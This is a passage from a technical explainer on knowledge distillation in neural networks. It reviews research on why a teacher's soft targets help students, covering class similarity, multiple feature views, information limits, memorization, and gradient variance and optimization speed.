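- **Weighting.** The student trains on the original labels, and each example's weight is proportional to the teacher's highest probability for it. The student never sees the other probabilities.
- **Shuffling.** The student trains on the teacher's outputs, but after the top class keeps its probability, the rest go to the other classes in random order.

The table gives their test error on CIFAR-100 in percent, for four versions of DenseNet, a convolutional network.

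| Network | Teacher | Full soft targets | Weighting | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

On average, full soft targets lowered the error by 0.99 points, shuffled ones by 0.38 and weighting by 0.11. According to the paper's text, weighting improved three of the four networks, but its table shows that weighting improved two, left one unchanged and made one worse.

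Shuffled targets contain no information about which classes resemble each other, so their gain must come from something else, such as the teacher's confidence in each example or the mere softness of the target. Resemblance probably accounts for less than the other 0.6 points, because shuffling also adds false resemblances, for example that a cat looks like a truck, and these may harm the student.

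The numbers are also noisy, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rows. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from each teacher with a different random seed. For the smallest network, the second student's error was 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first. That difference is larger than the gain from either control on any network.

On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, only five of eight students beat their teachers, and the average gain was under 0.1 points. Such small gains would make sense if much of the benefit came from comparing wrong classes, but most of those teachers already had error rates below 5%, which left little room for improvement.

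Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, corrected the weighting argument by showing that the ratio of the distillation gradient to the hard-label gradient grows with the teacher's probability for the *true* class, not with its highest probability. If a teacher gives 0.95 to a wrong class and 0.03 to the right one, the weighting control gives the example a large weight, whereas distillation barely pulls the student toward the label. The correction is right, but it can't explain why weighting did so badly on CIFAR-100, because Furlanello and colleagues' teachers generally classified all the training images correctly, which makes the two probabilities the same.

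Tang and colleagues divide what a teacher provides into three parts: general softening, as in label smoothing; relationships between classes; and the difficulty of each example. To measure these parts, they built artificial teachers that kept only part of the real teacher's information. One kept the real probability for the true class and spread the rest evenly. Another gave every example of a class the same target, based on how similar each pair of classes' weights were in the real teacher's final layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. On CIFAR-100 a ResNet-56 taught a ResNet-20, and on ImageNet a ResNet-152 taught a ResNet-50.

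| Training target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Class similarity only | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| True-class probability only | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Both combined | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full soft targets | 75.94 | 77.49 |

On CIFAR-100, the true-class probability alone gave three quarters of the full gain, and class similarity alone gave half. The two gains overlap because both artificial teachers also soften the labels. Compared with label smoothing, the true-class probability added 1.21 points, class similarity added 0.43, and the full targets added 2.07.

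The combination still fell 0.70 points short of the real teacher on CIFAR-100 and 0.32 points short on ImageNet. It doesn't capture resemblances that vary from example to example, such as the 2 that looks like a 7. That may well explain the gap, though Tang and colleagues averaged the two artificial targets, and another mixture might have done better.

Only some of the wrong-class probabilities matter. On CIFAR-100, keeping the teacher's 25 highest probabilities and spreading the remainder evenly over the other 75 classes gave 76.17% accuracy, slightly above that of the full target. On ImageNet, keeping the top 500 of 1,000 probabilities raised accuracy from 77.49% to 77.85%. The lowest probabilities seem to be mostly noise, which a high temperature amplifies.

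They also generated artificial data with 50 classes in ten groups and varied how similar the classes in a group were. With unrelated classes, the student reached 38.5% from labels, 56.0% from full soft targets and 57.1% from the true-class probability alone, so the rest of the target did not help. A student trained by the class-similarity teacher reached 51.9%, even though there were no similarities to learn, so softening must explain its gain over labels. With a similarity of 0.4, that student reached 57.2%, close to the 57.7% from full targets and ahead of the 56.3% from the true-class probability. Information about class similarity therefore helps when the classes are similar, but much of the benefit of distillation does not depend on it.

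A teacher can also lose this information while becoming more accurate. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that a teacher trained with label smoothing places all the examples of a class at about the same distance from every other class. In Tang and colleagues' version of the experiment, smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7% but lowered its student's from 76.0% to 75.0%.

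### Several ways to recognize a car

These experiments measure how much the wrong-class probabilities help, but they don't explain why a network with the same architecture as its teacher can't learn the same things from the labels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed an explanation based on what they call views.

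A view is a feature that is enough on its own to identify a class. Wheels, windows and headlights are views of a car. Most photographs of cars show several views, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

A simplified example has two classes, cars and cats, with two views of each: wheels and headlights for cars, eyes and ears for cats. Both views appear in 80% of a class's images, only the first in another 10%, and only the second in the last 10%. Every image also contains one of the other class's views at a tenth of the strength, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye.

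A network that trains on hard labels goes through these steps:

1. It picks up one view of each class. Which one depends on its random starting weights. Suppose it learns wheels for cars and ears for cats. It now classifies 90% of the training images correctly.
2. The loss on those images falls close to zero, so they hardly change the weights any more.
3. The remaining 10% show only headlights or only eyes. There are too few of them to teach the network a new feature, and it memorizes them from the random noise in each image.

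The network's accuracy is 100% on the training images and 90% on new ones. Most of the car pictures showed headlights, but the network already classified those pictures correctly and stopped learning from them.

Other networks with different starting weights will learn to recognize a car by its headlights. In an ensemble of ten, the chance that all ten learned the same one of the two views of a car is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%, so their average almost certainly uses both.

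Suppose a picture shows a car with both wheels and headlights, and the headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes. A single network that recognizes cats only by their ears scores car and cat in a ratio of 2 to 0. The ensemble includes networks that recognize cats by their eyes, so its ratio is 2 to 0.1. A student can match that 0.1 only by learning to detect a cat's eyes. Other car pictures contain traces of a cat's ears, so the student learns both views of a cat from pictures of cars. Hinton's student may have learned about 3s from other digits in much the same way.

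Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks with many classes and orthogonal features. If μ is roughly the share of images with only one view, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ. The ensemble and a student trained on its outputs each have an error of at most 0.01μ. In self-distillation, the student's error is at most 0.26μ. The student would have found one view by itself, and it learns the teacher's view from the soft targets. Each network misses a given view half the time, so both miss it a quarter of the time.

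They also trained standard image networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three of the six designs.

| Network | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 83.81 | 83.56 |

The experiments matched the predicted order of the methods but not the predicted sizes of their gains. According to the theorem, the student can match the ensemble, but in the experiments it got between 40% and 84% of the ensemble's gain. Self-distillation, which uses one teacher instead of ten, should have provided about half as much improvement as distilling the ensemble, but it provided between two thirds and nine tenths as much.

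Other results fit the theory better. If students of the ensemble have already learned most of the views, averaging several of them should add little. With ResNet-28-2, averaging ten ordinary networks added 4.8 points, while averaging ten distilled ones added 1.4. Allen-Zhu and Li also fed new networks only a quarter of the channels from a middle layer of a trained network. In one design, single-network accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.9%, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed at about 82.6%. The channels seem to contain many redundant features, and an ensemble collects the ones that individual networks miss.

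The theory also requires networks to learn their own features. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with models that only combine fixed, random features. Averaging ten models of one such type raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 31.9% to 38.3%, but a student trained on that ensemble reached only 31.4%. This may explain why Das and Sanghavi's students never beat their teachers when the labels were clean, since a frozen network cannot learn a missing view.

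Still, nobody has listed the views in a real dataset and checked that a particular soft target passed on a particular view. The evidence shows that networks with different random seeds learn different things and that soft targets transfer some of them, but other theories could also explain this.

### How much information is in a soft target?

A hard label for one of ten digits provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A soft target contains nine independent numbers. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) calculated how much faster a student can learn when it receives more of these numbers.

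The setting has S possible inputs and A classes. The student gets n random inputs, each with a class drawn from the teacher's distribution, and must reproduce that distribution. Its error is the total variation distance between its probabilities and the teacher's (half the sum of the absolute differences), averaged over inputs. The last column of the table uses 1,000 possible inputs, 100 classes and ten million examples, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

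| What the student receives with each input | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled class | √(SA/n) | 0.1 |
| The sampled class and its probability | SA/n | 0.01 |
| The probabilities of all classes | S/n | 0.0001 |

If the teacher gives the probability of every class, the student knows all of the teacher's probabilities for an input after seeing it once, so it makes errors only on inputs it hasn't seen. If the teacher gives only the sampled class and its probability, the student learns a class's probability only once that class is drawn. If the teacher gives only the sampled class, the student has to estimate every probability by counting how often each class is drawn. Zhao and Zhu proved that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, so the gaps between them come from the information the student receives rather than a poor choice of training method.

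The middle row matters for language models because some services have returned the probability of each generated token but not of the alternatives. Weighting each example's cross-entropy by that probability makes the student converge to the wrong distribution, however much data there is. It learns the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. Matching the log-probabilities by squared error, which is similar to Ba and Caruana's method of matching logits, avoids this problem.

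Zhao and Zhu point out that the rates don't reflect resemblance between classes. Their student treats each input as unrelated to the others, so it can't use one image of a 2 to learn about another, and they assume that the teacher's probabilities are the true ones. Their result therefore rests only on the earlier variance argument. Where one class has nearly all the probability, the error with hard labels also falls in proportion to 1/n.

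Experiments with very few images show a large effect on real data. Qin and colleagues picked random ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet18 on them, either with the original labels or with soft targets from a ResNet18 trained on the full dataset. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Images per class | Original labels | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 23.9 |
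| 50 | 20.4 | 47.9 |
| 200 | 37.8 | 56.8 |

The comparison is uneven because the teacher had learned from more than a million labeled images, while the student with ten per class had 10,000. As in Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain must come from what the teacher learned from images the student didn't get. Still, the results show that a few thousand soft targets can convey a lot of that knowledge. On TinyImageNet, Qin and colleagues estimate that soft targets from the best teacher for each budget are worth about six times as many images with hard labels.

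To find which probabilities carry this information, they swapped the probability of one class with that of the lowest-ranked class. Swapping a highly ranked class hurt the student badly, while classes further down behaved like noise. But the lower-ranked classes did matter in another test, where the teacher was barely trained and only 11% accurate. The student needed about 10 images per class to match this teacher when it had all 200 probabilities, and about 40 when it had only the top 32. A barely trained teacher spreads its probability over more classes than a fully trained one, so keeping only the top 32 discards more of it. Students trained on hard labels eventually overtook those that learned from this teacher, as one would expect with a teacher so inaccurate.

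Qin and colleagues also used an optimizer to search directly for the labels that would make a student learn best from a fixed set of images. The labels it found were most similar to those of a teacher stopped early, at around epoch 13 for one image per class and epoch 25 for ten. Since the search didn't use a teacher, this similarity is good evidence that these soft targets contain something students need.

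Their work challenged dataset distillation, which tries to condense a dataset into a few artificial images. The leading distillation methods also used soft labels, and random photographs with soft labels did about as well on ImageNet. Later papers have mostly agreed. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that random images with soft labels beat a whole family of these methods on four datasets, including ImageNet, but lost on TinyImageNet and on ImageWoof, a set of dog breeds. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* that the choice of images makes a negligible difference when students train on soft labels. The choice matters with hard labels, but only one of the nine methods they tested reliably beat random images on ImageNet.

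*Hard Labels In!* (2025) notes that soft labels often take up more space than the images they describe, so a dataset with only ten images per class may not be small once the labels are included. One method that Qin and colleagues tested stores 300 soft labels per image, one for each distorted version. With 1,000 classes, that is 300,000 numbers per image, about twice as many as in a 224 by 224 pixel color image itself.

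### When the teacher has only memorized

A soft target describes the teacher's function, including the parts that reflect only memorized examples. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed that a student can learn these parts too. They placed random points on a plane and gave each a random label from three classes, so the labels followed no pattern. After a teacher network memorized all the points, students trained on 60% of them and had to predict the labels of the other 40%.

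Students trained on the labels got about 30% right, which is what guessing would give. Students trained on the teacher's soft targets got about 50% right, although no rule connects one point's label to another's.

A student of a linear teacher can reproduce random labels it never saw by working out the teacher's weights from its soft targets. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights and has memorized 2,500 random labels. Each exact logit it outputs gives one equation in those weights, and 1,600 such equations are enough to solve for them all. A student that sees soft targets for 2,000 of the examples can therefore reconstruct the teacher and reproduce the other 500 labels. Behrens and Zdeborová found this perfect recovery in experiments with linear models, and a weaker effect in GPT-2, an early language model, after fine-tuning it on random sequences with random labels.

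Copying the teacher this closely can prevent a student from learning a better solution. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. On this task, networks memorize their training sums first and learn the general rule much later. The researchers trained the teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it learned the rule.

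At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of the teacher's training sums got all the rest of them right. On sums that the teacher had not been trained on, they did as badly as the teacher, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where the targets are almost hard labels, students with enough data learned the rule and outperformed the teacher. The softer targets contained more information about the teacher's function, but that function did badly on sums outside the teacher's training set.

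In ordinary language-model training, distillation seems to reduce memorization. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training example and checked whether they continued it with exactly the next 50. Distilled models did this less than half as often as models trained with standard fine-tuning. Students trained on soft outputs memorized about as often as those trained on hard outputs, but the hard-output students inherited 2.7 times as many examples specific to the teacher. Reciting 50 tokens verbatim is a much stricter test than naming one of three classes, so these students may still have absorbed weaker traces of what their teachers memorized.

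## Do soft targets give better gradients, and do these make a better student or a faster one?

A target affects a student only through the gradient, which sets how far each training step moves each weight. A teacher's outputs could therefore help by giving the student more useful gradients, even if they contained no new information. Hinton and colleagues wrote early on that soft targets with high entropy make the gradient vary much less from one example to the next, so the student can often train on less data and at a much higher learning rate (the size of each step).

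The gradient for each logit follows from two facts. The loss is L = −Σ p_k log q_k, and the softmax makes the derivative of log q_k with respect to z_j equal to 1 − q_j if k = j and −q_j otherwise. Because the targets add up to 1,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=-p_j+q_j\sum_k p_k=q_j-p_j$$

This is the student's probability minus the target probability. Training raises a logit when the difference is negative and lowers it when the difference is positive. For the cat photograph from the opening example, suppose the student outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.2 for truck.

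| Target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with the hard label | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Gradient with the soft target (T = 1) | −0.179 | −0.019 | 0.198 |

A hard label trains every output, as a soft target does, even though only one of its 183 entries on TIMIT is non-zero, as Ba and Caruana remark. The hard-label loss is −log q, where q is the student's probability for the labeled class, and q depends on every logit through the softmax. An untrained student that gives each of the 183 classes a probability of 0.0055 gets a gradient of −0.9945 on the labeled class's logit and 0.0055 on each of the other 182.

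A good teacher's soft targets give a more accurate gradient on each example than hard labels do. A hard label lowers the logit of every wrong class in proportion to the student's current probability for it, whatever the picture looks like. In the table, it lowers the logit for dog, although the teacher's target would raise it slightly. Similar photographs may be labelled "dog", and those labels raise it. Averaged over labels drawn from the true class probabilities, the hard-label gradient equals the gradient those probabilities would give. A good teacher's targets give nearly that gradient on every example.

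### Matching logits instead of probabilities

The gradient q_j − p_j is tiny wherever both probabilities are tiny, even if the student's logit is far from the teacher's. Ba and Caruana give the example of a teacher with logits of 10, 20 and 30, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.9999. A student with logits of 20, 20 and 30 is off by 10 on the first class, but its gradient there is only about 0.00005. They therefore trained their students to minimize the squared difference between the logits. If v_j is the teacher's logit, the gradient of ½(z_j − v_j)² is z_j − v_j, which is 10 here. They reported that this worked better than minimizing the KL divergence or the squared difference between probabilities, but gave no figures.

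Ba and Caruana also argued that logits preserve information that the softmax discards. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities as 10, 20 and 30, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They argued that the teacher has modeled these two cases very differently, and that a student trained on logits can learn the difference. It's doubtful that this helps, because the teacher's own loss is the same for any constant, so its training didn't favor one over another.

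Hinton and colleagues' version of distillation ignores the constant at every temperature, but at high temperatures it otherwise comes close to matching logits. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T. With K classes, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\approx\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+z_j/T}{K+\sum_k z_k/T}-\frac{1+v_j/T}{K+\sum_k v_k/T}\right)=\frac{z_j-v_j}{KT^2}$$

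where the last step assumes that the student's logits and the teacher's logits each average zero for every example. Apart from the factor 1/(KT²), this is the gradient of the squared difference. At a temperature of 20, the logits −10, 0 and 10 give probabilities of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, so the student can no longer neglect the first class.

A student sometimes does better when it doesn't match all of the teacher's logits. The teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, and a lower temperature gives them less weight in the student's training. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. A student that small cannot match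 all the logits, and it apparently did better when the very negative ones counted for less.

A shared temperature also forces the student to copy the size of the teacher's logits, not just their pattern. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, argue that this is too rigid for a small student. They repeated Hinton's derivation with separate temperatures and found that the gradient is zero when the student's logits equal the teacher's logits multiplied by the ratio of the student's temperature to the teacher's. With a teacher temperature of 4 and a student temperature of 2, the student's logits need to be only half as large as the teacher's.

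Luong and colleagues also picked out the 5% of CIFAR-100 training images for which the teacher's soft targets were sharpest at a temperature of 4. Using only the original labels for those images raised the student's accuracy by 0.08 to 0.87 points in all four pairs of networks they tried. The differences are small and come from three runs each, but they suggest that soft targets help little on the images the teacher classifies most confidently.

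### Hard labels keep pushing a student that is already right

Menon and colleagues' argument, described earlier, concerned the variance of the training loss. The variance of the gradient more directly affects stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step.

If a student already outputs 0.7 for the blurred photographs whose true probability of showing a cat is 0.7, every hard label still gives it a nonzero gradient. A "cat" label gives its cat logit a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and a "dog" label gives 0.7. These gradients average zero over many labels, since 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, but their variance is 0.21. With the true probabilities as the target, the gradient is always 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so the student does not change.

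Suppose this student has only one number to learn, the cat logit minus the dog logit. If it trains on hard labels at a learning rate of 0.1, its probability for cat keeps fluctuating around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, but the student takes roughly ten times as many steps to get near 0.7. If it trains on the true probabilities instead, it can use the higher rate and still settle at exactly 0.7.

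Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, proved this for a broader class of models. They assume a loss that is roughly bowl-shaped and a student that can represent the true class probabilities exactly. If θ_t is the student's list of weights after t steps, θ\* the best possible weights, η the learning rate and μ a measure of how steep the bowl is, then

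$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2+\frac{2\eta}{\mu}\,\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the average squared size of the gradient on single examples at the best weights. With hard labels σ² is positive, so the bound never falls to zero at a fixed learning rate. With the true class probabilities σ² is zero, so the last term disappears, and the proof holds for learning rates up to twice as high. Better targets therefore lower the level at which progress stops and may permit a higher learning rate, but they don't speed up early training at a given learning rate, because the factor (1 − ημ)ᵗ is the same in both cases.

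In practice the floor matters less than the bound implies, because engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and this reduces the wandering with any kind of target.

Morad and colleagues also model an imperfect teacher by adding random noise with variance ν to each true probability. They find that soft targets still reduce the gradient noise if ν is small enough. For the blurred photographs, their formulas give a gradient noise of 0.21 with hard labels and about 0.006 with a teacher whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. But they assume that the errors average zero and don't depend on the picture. A student trained on the earlier teacher, which always outputs 0.65, would settle at that wrong value even though it had no gradient noise.

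### Bayesian teachers

Morad and colleagues recommend Bayesian neural networks as teachers, to get closer to the true class probabilities. These networks have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, and the teacher's output is an average over several random draws of the weights. They tend to be better calibrated than ordinary networks. Morad and colleagues trained some from scratch and converted others from trained ordinary networks using the Laplace approximation. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, averaged over five runs, for four of their twelve pairs of networks. Each cell gives the teacher's accuracy and then the student's.

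| Teacher and student | Ordinary teacher | Bayesian from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, WRN-16-2 | 75.41 / 69.36 | 75.67 / 73.63 | 74.83 / 72.52 |
| VGG-13, WRN-40-1 | 74.46 / 67.90 | 74.72 / 71.37 | 73.95 / 70.87 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 73.23 / 75.92 | 74.61 / 76.92 | 72.72 / 76.30 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-34 | 75.41 / 76.82 | 75.67 / 77.63 | 74.83 / 76.23 |

Teachers trained as Bayesian networks produced the best students in all twelve pairs, with gains of 0.8 to 4.3 points over ordinary teachers. The results for the converted teachers are more informative, because each of these teachers was less accurate than the network it came from. Their students still did better in eleven of the twelve pairs, although in two of these the gain was under 0.1 points. This is further evidence that a teacher's probabilities matter apart from its accuracy.

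It is weaker evidence that gradient noise is the reason. Test accuracy did fluctuate up to 30% less over the last 50 epochs for students of Bayesian teachers. But replacing the teacher changes the solution the student is trained towards, as well as the noise in its updates. A gain of four points seems too large to come from less noise. Averaging over random weights also makes the teacher a kind of ensemble, which could help for the reasons Allen-Zhu and Li gave.

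### The teacher's gradient as a correction

When the student trains on a mixture of labels and teacher outputs, another way of writing the gradient shows where the reduction in noise comes from. Let λ be the weight on the teacher and 1 − λ the weight on the original label y, with both terms at a temperature of 1. The target is then (1 − λ)y + λp, and the gradient for the logits is

$$q-(1-\lambda)y-\lambda p=(q-y)-\lambda\,(p-y)$$

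The first bracket is the student's ordinary label gradient, and the second is the gradient the teacher would get from the same label. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) shows that the same relation holds exactly for the weights in self-distillation with linear models, where the distillation gradient is the student's gradient minus λ times the teacher's. For deep networks the relation is approximate, though it was fairly close in the paper's experiment with a small network trained on MNIST.

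Subtracting the teacher's gradient reduces the noise because both gradients contain the same random label. Suppose the student outputs 0.6 for cat on a blurred photograph and the teacher outputs 0.65.

| Weight on the teacher | Gradient if the label is "cat" | Gradient if the label is "dog" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −0.400 | 0.600 | −0.100 |
| λ = 0.5 | −0.225 | 0.275 | −0.075 |
| λ = 1 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

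At λ = 1 the label has no effect, so the noise is gone, but the average push toward 0.7 is half as strong as it should be, and the student will stop at 0.65. Safaryan and colleagues therefore call the variance reduction partial. Giving the teacher more weight removes more noise but adds more bias. The best weight is close to 1 for a teacher that has almost minimized its training loss and close to 0 for a poor one.

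Their main theorem has the same form as the bound above, with the same speed term. At the best λ, the floor is proportional to the smaller of the learning rate and a multiple of the teacher's distance from the lowest possible training loss. A badly trained teacher therefore does no harm if λ is well chosen, and a teacher that reaches the lowest possible training loss removes the floor.

If the teacher has fitted every training label, the second bracket in the gradient formula is zero and the teacher has no effect. A student of the same design could also fit every label, so there would be no gradient noise to remove at its optimum. This mechanism therefore probably explains little of the gain from self-distillation when large networks have nearly memorized their training sets.

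Safaryan and colleagues tested the theory with linear classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network, training for 100 epochs at a fixed learning rate. With a teacher trained by ordinary SGD, an intermediate λ, the weight on the teacher's soft targets, gave the lowest training loss. With a teacher trained almost to the optimum by a more exact method, a higher λ always gave a lower loss. Removing the bias by adding back the teacher's average gradient over the whole training set lowered the loss further. All these losses were measured on the original labels, so students fitted those labels better when they trained partly on the teacher's soft targets. If the teacher were only preventing overfitting, we would expect them to fit the labels worse. However, a lower training loss does not show whether a student is more accurate on new data.

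### The same solution, sooner

Xie and colleagues go further and argue that soft targets help only by improving optimization. Their main results are for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, where the teacher receives every feature and the student receives only some. The student trains either on the labels or on the teacher's outputs, never on a mixture.

With unlimited data, both kinds of training lead the student to the same weights. More surprisingly, the same is true of any fixed dataset, even though the teacher's outputs differ from the labels on almost every example. Let x_i be the teacher's features for example i, v_i the student's subset of them, y_i the label and ŷ_i the fitted teacher's output. The teacher has minimized its loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero, and

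$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)\,x_i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)\,v_i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i y_i v_i=\sum_i \hat y_i v_i$$

This means the teacher's errors are uncorrelated with each of the teacher's features, and therefore with the student's. The targets affect the student's solution only through the last sum, so replacing the labels with the teacher's outputs doesn't change the solution.

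We can check this with three data points, where x is 0, 1 and 2 and the labels are 0, 3 and 3. A teacher that fits a straight line by least squares gets a slope of 1.5 and outputs 0.5, 2 and 3.5. A student that can only output a constant learns the average target, which is 2 for both the labels and the teacher's outputs. But the labels differ from 2 by −2, 1 and 1, while the teacher's outputs differ by −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The mean squared difference falls from 2 to 1.5, so the gradients from single examples are smaller on average.

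Xie and colleagues proved that this is what happens in general. After many steps of SGD, the error in the student's averaged weights has a covariance of H⁻¹CH⁻¹/t, where H describes the curvature of the loss and C the gradient noise at the solution. H is the same for both kinds of target. With unlimited data, the noise terms differ by

$$C_{\text{labels}}-C_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,v v^{\top}\big]$$

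which is zero only if the teacher's features determine the label. On a fixed dataset the teacher's outputs are less noisy with high probability, provided the dataset is large enough and the labels are not close to deterministic.

In the radiologist example, the label variance was 0.21 for a student that sees only the scan, and a teacher that also had the patients' files reduced it to 0.09. Because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the distilled student would need 43% as many steps to reach the same precision, but it would not end up any more accurate.

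In Xie and colleagues' simulations with logistic regression, the best starting learning rate was 1.0 for the teacher's outputs and 0.03 or 0.1 for labels, depending on the student's size. Since 1.0 was the highest rate they tried, the real difference may be larger. At least for a simple model, this supports Hinton and colleagues' remark that soft targets permit much higher learning rates.

### A speed-up without any noise

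Their other mathematical model has no random labels, so its speed-up must have a different cause. The task is to approximate a symmetric matrix M, whose eigenvalues are all non-negative, by xxᵀ for a single vector x. The best x points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The teacher is the best rank-r approximation of M, which keeps the r largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. Gradient descent from a random start finds the same best xxᵀ whether the student's target is M or the teacher's approximation of M.

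At each step, the part of x along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i is multiplied by 1 + η(λ_i − ‖x‖²). Suppose λ₁ is 1, the learning rate η is about 0.32, and x has nearly reached its final length of 1. A useless direction with an eigenvalue of 0.7 then shrinks by a factor of about 0.90 per step and takes 69 steps to become a thousand times smaller. If the teacher has set that eigenvalue to zero, the factor is 0.68 and the same reduction takes 18 steps. The teacher has removed structure that the student could not represent and would otherwise have had to unlearn. This is close to Ba and Caruana's idea of simpler targets, except that the final answer is no better.

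The benefit is limited because any teacher with rank above 1 keeps the second-largest eigenvalue, and the error in that direction shrinks as slowly as before. If the second eigenvalue is 0.8, that error takes 106 steps to become a thousand times smaller with either target. Distillation is faster overall only when the deleted directions together account for much of the error. Xie and colleagues could therefore prove faster convergence only for very large matrices, whose size must grow with the required precision, and only with some fixed probability over the random start. In simulations with 500 × 500 matrices, distillation was faster when the teacher's rank was close to the student's and the deleted eigenvalues were relatively large.

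### Clothes and web pages

Xie and colleagues also tried logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They broke each picture down into its principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between pictures. The teacher received all the components and the students only 100, 300 or 500. At all three sizes, distilled students approached the best weights in fewer steps, even at the learning rate that worked best for training on the hard labels. This confirms the theory in a case where nearly all its assumptions hold, though Xie and colleagues measured distance to the best weights and not accuracy on new pictures.

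The experiment on language models is a harder test because none of the theorems cover it. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and many sentences can continue in several ways. Nobody knows the true variance of the next token, so Xie and colleagues used a model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, as a substitute. They trained a GPT-2 medium model on 7.1 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset, then sorted the rest of the text into 13 subsets by the model's entropy, from lowest to highest. On each subset, they trained a new GPT-2 medium teacher and two GPT-2 small students. One student learned from the actual next tokens and the other from the teacher's probabilities.

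The distilled student reached the same validation loss in fewer steps on all 13 subsets, and the reduction was largest on the subsets with high entropy. The theory predicts this because labels are noisier when the text is more uncertain, so the teacher has more noise to remove.

Part of the saving may simply come from data the teacher saw and the student didn't, as in Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments. Each teacher trained on 6.1 billion tokens and each student on 2.48 billion, so the teacher had learned from about two and a half times as many labels. The teacher's advantage from this extra data might also be larger on unpredictable text.

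### Is it only speed?

The claim that distillation leaves the final solution unchanged depends on several assumptions, and the three data points show what happens without them.

Soft targets and labels lead to the same student only if the teacher has no regularization. Suppose the teacher's loss includes a penalty equal to its squared slope, which lowers the slope from 1.5 to 1. A student that also fits a straight line, but without a penalty, will learn a slope of 1 from the teacher and 1.5 from the labels. If noise had exaggerated the slope, the distilled student will predict new points better, and more training on the labels would not close the gap. The gains from self-distillation proved by Das and Sanghavi, and by Pareek and colleagues, come from regularized teachers. Stopping the teacher early has a similar effect, because the gradient of its loss is not yet zero.

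The teacher's features must also include the student's. If the teacher can output only a constant, it gives 2 for every point, and a student that could have fitted a slope learns a flat line instead. Distillation then makes the final solution worse. Neural networks that learn their own features rarely satisfy this condition exactly. A convolutional teacher and a fully connected student don't, and two copies of the same network with different random seeds may not either.

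If the teacher trained on more data than the student, its errors on the student's examples need not cancel out. Suppose the teacher has seen further points that show the true slope is 1. It can pass on a slope close to 1, while a student trained on the original three labels will settle on 1.5. In practice, this lasting gain in accuracy is often the main reason for using a teacher.

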